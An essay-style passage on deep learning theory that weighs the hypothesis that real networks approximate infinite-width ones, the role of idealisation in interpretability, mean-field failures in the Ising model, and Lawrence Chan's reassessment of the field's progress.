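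### The Discretization Hypothesis

The Discretization Hypothesis of Simon and colleagues treats real networks as approximations to infinite ones, whereas physicists usually treat an infinite system as an approximation to a large finite one. They compare this to solving a differential equation on a computer. Suppose y starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its own value. The exact answer at time 1 is 0.368. Computing it in ten equal steps gives 0.349, and using a hundred gives 0.366. The ten-step answer is of interest only as an approximation to the exact one that takes less computation. On this view, a network of width 512 approximates an infinitely wide one in the same way. Depth, learning rate, batch size and the amount of data might work similarly.

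If this hypothesis is right, the features of a real network would be those of the infinite one plus some error, which would shrink as the network grew. The evidence for this is that wider networks generally perform better under μP, that good learning rates often carry over from narrow networks to wide ones, and that the loss seems to approach a definite value as width grows. Simon and colleagues add that little of the mathematical work on large models makes sense without the hypothesis, though they list it among the field's open problems.

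They also say the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that one could not get in any other way. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that finite size typically makes performance worse while saving data, time, memory and computation.

This standard is hard to meet. When Vyas and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones. Finite width helped there, but only in one unusual setting, and stopping the wide networks earlier might have the same effect. Large learning rates are a better candidate for meeting the standard, because they steer training towards regions where the loss surface curves less, which sometimes helps networks generalise. But Simon and colleagues cite work showing that, for several optimisers that use all the data at every step, smooth training with an added penalty on curvature closely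 follows the real training path, so the benefit is available without large steps.

Supporters of the hypothesis can almost always defend it by changing the infinite system. Once theorists understand a benefit of finite size well enough to express it mathematically, they can add a term for it. The hypothesis can therefore be tested properly only if its supporters say beforehand which additions they would allow.

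The proposed test also measures performance rather than features. In Cammarata's example, a small network has a single car neuron and a larger one has many. The larger network may well perform better, as the hypothesis predicts, but it isn't obvious that the single neuron is an inaccurate version of the many. A more relevant test would track features as width increases and check whether they stabilize or keep splitting into new ones.

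### Idealisation in interpretability

Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that interpretability can't avoid idealisation. They write that interpreting a mechanism means having a simplified model that one understands and that accounts well for what the real network does. Sparse autoencoders, for example, borrow an idealised picture from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing signals from a few active components. If every interpretation involves an idealisation, mean-field theory is not unusually flawed for treating finite networks as infinitely wide.

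They also think it makes sense to ask whether a particular mechanism carries over from infinite networks to real ones, but not whether a real model as a whole is in the mean-field regime, because the regimes are defined only for infinite networks. This distinction is a good answer to critics who reject the theory outright, and it fits the mixed results of the four tests.

However, the argument defends idealisation in general and doesn't show that any particular idealisation is a good one. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how the block stacks, but not how it floats. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice proposes that an idealised model can justifiably be used to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class. For mean-field theory, one would have to show this separately for each mechanism.

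Mean-field theories can also give wrong predictions in physics. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and influence only their neighbours. Mean-field theory replaces the neighbours with an average over the whole grid. It predicts that, just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation varies as the square root of the distance from that temperature. In two dimensions, the correct power is 1/8. At 1% below the critical temperature, ignoring constants, the prediction is 0.1 and the correct value is about 0.56. In one dimension, mean-field theory predicts a phase transition that doesn't exist. Each tiny magnet in a two-dimensional grid has only four neighbours, so their average fluctuates too much to be replaced by the average over the whole grid.

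Vaintrob and Greenspan cite the two-dimensional Ising model as a case where the simple mean-field approach fails. They expect it to work better for neural networks because each neuron interacts with so many others. That expectation is reasonable for a mechanism spread over hundreds of similar neurons, but not for one that relies on three. Vaintrob and Greenspan also accept that real networks are far more complex than the ones they can solve, and their research group is studying whether renormalisation could help.

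### Progress without a theory of features

In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Lawrence Chan (2026) partly takes back the scepticism of a recent review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, after returning to the older literature. Chan had remembered μP as the achievement of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, but it built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks and on the mean-field theory of two-layer networks. Chan concludes that this tradition has made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that experiments confirmed.

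In the post, Chan does not claim that the theory explains deep learning. Chan considers a strong theory "far from established" if it is meant to explain why trained networks generalise, why particular architectures work and which features they learn.

The praise is deserved, but it only weakly supports the infinite-width account of shared features. The clearest practical success is learning-rate transfer, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the best learning rate can settle while the loss is still some way from its limit. A commenter on Chan's post similarly complained that μP merely keeps activation sizes stable. Chan agreed that μP has little direct bearing on safety but defended it as evidence that theory can produce concrete results.

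Defenders of the theory can answer Chan's doubt with modular addition, where the equations do predict which features appear. A footnote to the post names the paper by Rubin and colleagues as the closest work Chan knows of. But modular addition is only one artificial task. Simon and colleagues similarly concede that a mathematical theory of learning will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own and will need to be combined with interpretability research.

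To settle whether a limit explains learned features or only approximates them, someone would have to derive the features of a network trained on natural data before looking inside it, then find them across seeds and widths. The closest result so far is from Karkada and colleagues, who used the statistics of text, and not an infinite-width limit, to derive the circle that the months of the year form in a model's representations.
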